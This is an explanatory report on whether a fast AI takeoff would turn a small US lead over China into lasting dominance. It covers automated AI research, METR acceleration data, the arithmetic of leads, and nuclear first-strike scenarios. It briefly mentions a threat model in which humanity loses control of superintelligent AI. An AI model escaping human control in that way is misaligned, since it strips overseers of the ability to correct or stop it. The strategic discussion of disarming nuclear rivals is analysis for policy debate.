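# Takeoff beliefs and the AI race with China: why researchers and policymakers become China hawks

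## What takeoff, decisive advantage and China hawk mean

Many American officials, technology executives and researchers describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China that the United States has to win. Some of them are concerned with commercial advantage. Others expect that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that progress will then speed up sharply, and that whichever country is ahead at that point could stay ahead for good.

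Several people who expect this, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, including casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and in the essay's passage on China, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." By September he had grown worried enough about safety to ask the whole industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Yet he still held that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a similar case. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that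 opposes such a race, both men think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching the most advanced AI before authoritarian states do.

Wanting one's own country to be the first to build a technology one fears makes sense only if somebody will build it anyway and it matters a great deal who does. How much it matters depends on what people believe about a few things for which the debate has its own terms.

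### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The same system could draft a contract and repair a hospital's software to a professional standard. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, give the common definition as matching or outperforming humans on *most* cognitive tasks, which AI would achieve sooner.

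Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, it might find in a week drugs that would take the world's pharmacologists decades to find. Some people set the bar higher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, as it would if AGI appeared one January and superintelligence the following June. A takeoff that lasted twenty years would be slow. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect AI to speed up the building of better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Amodei described it in September 2026 as "starting to happen across the industry". Takeoff is easy to confuse with timelines,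 which are about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI very soon and a slow takeoff after it, or AGI in 2050 and a fast one.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses to.

In this debate, a lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead in frontier models, the most capable models of their day, at roughly two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. Such figures generally measure how long Chinese companies took to match an existing American model, and the next gap may be longer or shorter.

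Compute is the computing power, mostly advanced chips, that companies use to train and run AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, wrote in testimony to a House committee that American data centres are reaching gigawatt size, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and contain hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He thought the United States would hold the decisive advantage if compute and a race to AGI were all that mattered.

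Export controls are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The standard example is the rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022. Earlier restrictions applied to particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the 2022 rules instead targeted the computing power behind frontier AI as a whole.

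Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts how White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The accusation matters to the argument about leads because a follower that distils can close some of the gap with far less compute than the leader used, and chip controls do little to stop distillation.

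### A short chronology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing a race to that year. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The US introduced chip controls in October 2022 and added restrictions in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay arguing that the free world had to reach superintelligence first. The same year, a congressional commission on relations with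 China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump rejected the idea. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his wish to keep American dominance over China.

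### Three kinds of China hawk

A China hawk sees China as the main rival and favours policies to stay ahead of it or hold it back. Hawks in the AI debate differ over what the United States would lose by coming second.

Some hawks think it would lose everything. This report calls them takeoff hawks because their case rests on a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues call their belief the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming economic and military superiority, and its operators keep the system under control. Adherents of what they call the extinction doctrine expect similarly rapid progress but think humanity would lose control of the system. Many experts hedge between the two doctrines, which partly explains how one person can fear AI and also want to be first to build it.

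Takeoff hawks tend to favour strict chip controls, rapid growth in domestic compute and close work with allies. Amodei's "entente strategy", from a 2024 essay, combines all three, with a group of democracies scaling up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the Biden administration also wanted both to let American companies pursue AGI and to slow China's progress. Transformer traces the 2022 controls partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Both accounts are by critics of the race idea, and an administration's motives are hard to establish from outside.

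Market hawks think the world should run on American technology. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI czar, defined victory in almost those words. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful "distraction" that events had all but disproved, and told a conference in September 2025 that he measured American success by market share, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. If AGI is not imminent, success depends on whose chips, models and standards other countries adopt over decades. Market hawks therefore favour exports, fewer rules for AI companies and faster approval of data centres. The 2025 Action Plan largely takes this approach.

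The remaining hawks, called security hawks here, worry about the military balance or human rights, and would do so whatever the pace of AI. The military argument requires only that AI be useful. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company and Pentagon contractor, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting "wins", a claim that could apply equally to earlier technologies such as radar. The human rights argument starts from what the Chinese state already does with technology. The Center for American Progress describes China as the top exporter of surveillance equipment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the Action Plan objects to Chinese influence on international standards for facial recognition. Security hawks favour military spending on AI and controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and those moved by human rights would add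 limits on trade in surveillance technology. They can describe the contest in stark terms without relying on a takeoff forecast. In June 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" of the AI contest and China the "supervillain", in remarks relayed by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*.

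The groups disagree about selling chips to China. At the conference where Krishnan spoke, Amodei said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, took a middle position, arguing that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that American technology should also spread abroad. Security hawks sided with Amodei for reasons of their own. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration called the government's turn towards sales a danger to the country's "economic and military edge".

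Much of this dispute is about timing. A takeoff hawk who expects the decisive period within a few years cares about how many chips China has during those years, and hardly at all about who supplies the Chinese market in 2040. A market hawk expects no such period, and so worries that every chip the United States withholds becomes an order for a Chinese manufacturer. Sacks argued on these grounds that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. The evidence is mixed. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) agrees that Chinese policymakers now have reason to redouble their efforts to build a self-reliant chip industry. But they seem to want self-reliance even when they can buy American chips. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (Bureau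 of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips instead (eWeek, *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*), which makes it harder to argue that sales will keep China dependent.

By late 2026 Congress was moving back towards controls. The immediate cause, a spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had little to do with takeoff. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the scandal led House Speaker Mike Johnson to speak in November of a growing consensus for limiting chip exports to China. The bills under discussion would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict Chinese access to sensitive chipmaking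 equipment, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Hawks also disagree about domestic AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz holds that beating China must come before regulating AI safety, and opponents of a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Market hawks like this argument. A takeoff hawk who also fears losing control of AI has a reason to want safety rules, and Amodei has lobbied for both regulation and chip controls. Hawks are also split over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Trump administration reportedly considered acting against them, but American technology companies objected, and as of September 2026 the administration had not acted.

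These labels describe arguments better than they describe people. Amodei, for example, argues from both takeoff and human rights. One way to tell which argument a position depends on is to suppose that takeoff turns out to be slow. The takeoff hawk's case then loses most of its force, while a security hawk has no need to change position. Some writers would not count every market hawk as a hawk. UnHerd (2025) distinguishes national security hawks from "accelerationists", who sound hawkish but carry on with business as usual, and it cites Nvidia's lobbying against export controls. Doubting a market hawk's sincerity is reasonable in some cases, but a person can sincerely believe that selling chips keeps America ahead, and that belief meets the definition.

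### Competing, racing and arms races

Two parties compete when each tries to do better than the other. Racing is a narrower term for developing AI faster than one would otherwise think prudent, in order to be first. A company that skips tests it considers necessary because a rival is about to release a model is racing, while one that releases quickly because it believes its model is safe is only competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the reasoning behind racing on 8 September 2026, when he said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Whether that amounts to racing depends on whether he would otherwise think a pause wise.

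Racing also need not involve a foreign country. American AI companies race one another, and Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" among them. One side can also be racing while its rival is only competing, or is competing at something else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses the word "races" more loosely, and Chan has described Chinese developers as "racing" in efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Under the narrower definitions, most of this is competition rather than racing.

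In an arms race, rival states each build up military power in response to the other's build-up. American politicians use the phrase freely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", alongside milder talk of beating China from Cruz and winning against it from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is some sign of a military build-up. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) finds that AI does not yet show the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The American budget is also evidence about only one side, while calling the competition an arms race makes a claim about China's conduct too, and about what each government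 is responding to.

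## How takeoff speed can widen a small lead

By most estimates, the best Chinese AI models are a few months behind the best American ones. In most industries, a gap of that size would decide only a few contracts, but takeoff hawks think it could matter far more in AI. In a fast takeoff, the leader could soon have models many times as capable as its rival's while still being only a few months ahead.

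### AI that does AI research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any dramatic acceleration in AI development that AI itself causes.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how the process could work with today's technology. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. Once its models can do research as well as an expert, at running costs like those of today's models, the company's compute would support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI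 researchers would look for ways to make models more capable and cheaper to train and run. The company could use each improvement almost at once, so the same chips would support more and better AI researchers, who would look for the next improvement. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

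Parts of the loop already exist. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. People still have to step in often, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

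*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three ways AI could accelerate its own progress. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it could eventually help to build and run chip factories as well, so that far more chips are produced. The two broader explosions would start more gradually, because new chips and factories take years. They would also involve many more companies and countries, whereas a software explosion could take place inside a single company. The argument about small leads is therefore strongest for a software explosion. A full-stack explosion would give a follower more time, and would presumably favour countries that can build things quickly, such as China.

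### What could stop the loop

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If every improvement takes more work than the one before, a growing number of AI researchers might only keep progress at its old pace. Economists summarize the balance between growing research effort and harder discoveries in a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If AI does all the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate when it is exactly 1, and accelerates when it is above 1. An analysis by Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues rely on gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited historical data and are very uncertain.

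The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that this claim rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists his paper as one of the two strongest critiques available. Thorstad notes that doubling the density of chips came to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, that physical resources will run short, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs to it. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power produced only roughly linear gains.

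The chess evidence is weaker than it looks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength, so a steady climb in Elo is exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chip evidence is better, but it shows only that ideas get harder to find, which nobody in this debate denies. AI researchers, unlike human ones, could perhaps multiply a hundredfold in a few years to compensate. Thorstad's argument is most persuasive against the largest forecasts. A takeoff that made progress five times as fast and then levelled off would be consistent with much of what he says, and it would still enlarge a lead.

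A shortage of compute may limit progress more than a shortage of ideas. Researchers have to test ideas with experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. The limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Compute would limit progress less if small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. AI companies already make some predictions of this kind, but nobody knows how far the method extends.

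Some steps also take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though companies can make training more efficient, and improving a model after its main training is quicker. Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn by making attempts and checking the results, but in biology checking may require a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

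Ord argues that the time the loop takes to complete one cycle, which he calls the generation time, matters more than how much each cycle adds. A toy example from 1985 shows why. Computing speed doubles in two years, and AI running on the faster machines then needs only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the loop to run infinitely many times, in ever shorter intervals. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because the steps that matter most have some minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better training methods take months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades.

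### How much faster progress has become

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

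More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

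METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute deserves part of the credit. In one model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but with compute fixed, labour would have to grow about three and a half times to have the same effect. This matters for takeoff because a company can copy its AI researchers much faster than it can add chips.

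Davidson, who co-wrote the three-types paper, thinks METR's findings make early automation of AI research much more likely but an explosion only moderately more likely. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he breaks the loop into three links. Better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to raise total research effort even though compute is limited, and the extra effort has to produce better models. He found strong new evidence for the first link. On the second, he thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strictest views about compute, but that compute could still become the limit a little later. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling rules out less than that. Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable" but expects progress to become two to three times faster in any case once AI does all the research.

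Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, and stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Both forecasts depend on whether the acceleration compounds. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability that AI has not yet reached.

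### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two countries improve along the same path, with one *L* months behind the other. If ability doubles every *d* months, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. If *d* is 3.6 months, leads of 3, 7 and 24 months make the leader about 1.8, 3.9 and 100 times as capable.

As long as the doubling time stays the same, so does the ratio. A leader that is 1.8 times as capable as its rival today will still be 1.8 times as capable in two years, after both have improved enormously. The lead widens when progress speeds up, not merely when it is fast. The effect is large, because halving the doubling time squares the ratio.

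| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 15 | 10,000 |

In the most explosive models, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A common example is the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*², where *A* is ability, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Doubling ability quadruples the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The solution is *A* = 1/(*ks*), where *s* is the time left before the curve turns vertical. A follower *L* months behind on the same curve has *s* + *L* months left, so the leader is (*s* + *L*)/*s* times as capable. If the follower stays three months behind throughout, the leader is only 1.25 times as capable a year before the vertical point. The ratio rises to 4 with one month left, and to 31 with a tenth of a month, or about three days,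 left.

Both formulas are illustrations, and no real curve becomes vertical. If the generation time has a minimum, as Ord expects, growth would start at today's pace, speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some ceiling. The leader's advantage would grow while progress was speeding up and stay large during the fast exponential. At ten times the present speed, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, a ratio of about 320 between leader and follower. The advantage would shrink near the ceiling if the follower could reach the same one. So even a very fast takeoff might give the leader only a temporary advantage, unless the leader used that time to make it permanent.

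The two sides may also improve at different rates. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and to better models that help with the research. It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and has an interest in tight chip controls, but the mathematics supports its general point. If two rivals are level a year before the leader's curve turns vertical, and one improves at half the other's rate at any given level of ability, the slower one will be behind by a factor of 6.5 eleven months later. In a fast takeoff, an advantage in compute could therefore give a country a large lead in models even if it started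 with none.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the current gap depend on what one compares. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and hoped that tighter controls could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. The leads of 3, 7 and 24 months in the arithmetic above match Raschka's estimate, the top of Epoch's range and the most that Anthropic hopes for.

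Neither Raschka nor Epoch measured the gap between the two countries' best models. Chinese companies have begun to keep their strongest models closed, according to Anthropic, so comparisons of open-weight models may overstate how far China is behind. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them, and these internal models are the ones that would drive a feedback loop. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the lead that matters for takeoff is longer than the public one.

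The ratios also don't measure national power. METR's doubling time is for the length of tasks that models can handle, so a ratio of 1.8 means that when the leader's models can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower's can handle tasks of about 15 hours. How much this difference matters depends on how many copies of a model each country can run and what its companies and armed forces do with them. The ratios are also rough, because they combine METR's doubling time with Raschka's gap, and the two come from different tests. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has units of equal size in the way that degrees Celsius do. Ability may be doubling on one reasonable scale while rising by the same amount each month on another, so the ratio between two countries depends on the scale.

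Time horizons also leave out a good deal of what researchers do. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Ord adds that a model's horizon could in principle become infinite without the model being as intelligent as a person, because this would only mean that it never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

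### What shrinks a lead

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier partly by distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation works only on models the follower can use. A leader that kept its best model private during a takeoff would prevent followers from distilling it, but would also give up the revenue from selling access.

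Spies could steal a model before its release. A thief who copied its weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately have the leader's current model and would then be limited mainly by compute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts expect spying to make any advantage short-lived for this reason. Trade secrets about how to build AI systems are also valuable. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms.

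Much knowledge spreads legally. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Chinese companies could use it as soon as they read the paper. Researchers who change employers also bring unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. Wu Yonghui, for example, left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. AI companies now guard such knowledge more closely. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

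All of these routes take time, and each week of delay would matter more in a fast takeoff. Suppose a follower can copy whatever the leader does within a month. On the curve that turns vertical, copying would reduce the leader's advantage from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 one month before the vertical point. Three days before that point, the leader would still be 11 times as capable as the follower. In a slow takeoff, a month's delay would hardly matter.

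### When a technology is a race

The blogger Scott Alexander used a similar contrast in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) to question the idea of an AI race with China. He pointed out that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his success did not make the United States rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford did well from cars, and Toyota later did too. Computers spread similarly. The clearest exceptions are weapons in wartime. The United States got nuclear weapons only four years before the Soviet Union, but in time to use them against Japan.

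Building the car first did not keep Germany ahead. Benz built his car there in the 1880s, but by the Second World War the United States built far more motor vehicles, and the German army still depended heavily on horses. America's advantage may have mattered, but it came from its larger industry and its access to oil. A German government that had set out in 1886 to "win the car race" would have gained little by building the car a few months sooner.

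Alexander thinks AI would follow the usual pattern if takeoff were slow. One country might have better models for a while, others would catch up, and the balance of power would depend on many other things. He thinks it makes sense to call AI a race only if takeoff is fast, because the follower could not count on having decades, or even months, to catch up before the leader's AI was far beyond its own.

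## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

Takeoff hawks expect the leader in AI to use a temporary lead to make its position permanent. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other superiority sufficient to enable a project to "achieve complete world domination".

Most kinds of superiority fall well short of lasting dominance. The United States had a large military edge over its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that it failed to achieve its political aims in all three. Economic leadership may give even less control. America had the larger economy throughout the Cold War but could not dictate to the Soviet Union. A monopoly on a technology ends when someone else learns to make it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a test that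 separates these cases from a decisive advantage. An advantage is decisive only if its holder can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to improve its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom leaves willingness out of his definition and treats it as a separate question.

### Why a front-runner might gain a decisive advantage

Rivals developing the same technology rarely succeed at the same time. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union achieved six technologies with military or symbolic value. The gaps ranged from about a month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that if an AI takeoff is fast, by which he meant it takes weeks at most, two projects are very unlikely to go through it at the same time.

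A slower takeoff could also widen the gap between close rivals if it sped up near the end. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI begins to contribute most of its own improvement.

Copying normally helps the follower, but Bostrom thinks it could become harder as the gap grows, because the follower may no longer understand what the leader is doing. A leader that relied on AIs to do its research would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to recruit.

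The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an opposing view in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He wrote that a small group, even with better technology, will do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a serious objection to the idea that a company could take over the world, but a much weaker one when the leader is a superpower. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so it would have to triple its output to match all other countries combined.

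### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a far longer lead than any current estimate of its lead in AI. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or could have obtained one by building a large arsenal and threatening to destroy any foreign nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Senior officers also argued for preventive war, according to Pimpale, but President Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll.

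The United States also tried to bargain. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed the technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the American monopoly on nuclear weapons was ever decisive. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that American bombers would have had to get past a good air force. Either the monopoly was not enough for dominance, or American leaders had a decisive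 advantage and were unwilling to accept the consequences of using it.

Bostrom argues that a first strike would be much more tempting if a country had a large enough technological lead to disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone. But the country would have to develop this ability before it lost its lead. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese companies to reach superintelligence soon after American ones. Unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", he sees no obvious reason why America would keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

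### Getting past nuclear weapons

China's nuclear weapons deter an attack as long as its leaders can order retaliation, enough weapons survive a first strike, and those weapons can reach something the attacker values. A country that wanted to dominate China would have to eliminate at least one of these conditions.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance" and that a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that no lead in AI would make it safe to invade a nuclear power that has arranged its forces well. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International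 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and Perry World House, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* that dominance is possible in theory, as Pimpale summarizes their position, but expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the game theory of racing, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Suppose the strike succeeds with probability π and costs *I* to carry out, and that failure brings retaliation costing *D*. Victory must then be worth at least

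*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is small, a strike with an even chance of success makes sense only if the gain from victory is at least as large as the loss from retaliation. With a 99% chance, the gain needs to be only about a hundredth of the loss. The paper treats AGI as a different case, on the premise that the first country to get it would dominate absolutely and face no credible retaliation. Fearon challenges that premise in his chapter. He doubts that AI could bring the chance of success close to 100%, and he doubts that a leader could ever know that it had.

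A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would need the least new hardware. An AI would have to penetrate the systems that carry launch orders, stay hidden, and disable them all at the same moment. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces even before the leader had deployed its new AI widely. But Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took several years to prepare. Mateusz notes that much of that work was gathering intelligence and arranging the conditions for the attack, which is harder to automate than writing code.

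Nuclear powers already isolate much of their command systems from outside networks. Fearon recommends doing this more rigorously and combining strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. Such codes would stop forged orders, though not jamming. A government could also automate part of the launch decision, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system, but this would increase the risk of an accidental war. A country that lost its communications would still have its weapons, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the country restored its communications.

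To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker has to find them. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest of today's submarines, as well as mobile missile launchers on land. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones infiltrating a country to sabotage its nuclear forces. The attacker would first have to manufacture the sensors, drones and missiles and put them in place without alarming its rival.

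The attack would also have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. By the formula above, the benefit of victory would have to be about 1.7 times the harm from retaliation. If the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 90%. A single surviving launcher would do less damage than a whole arsenal, but it could still destroy a city.

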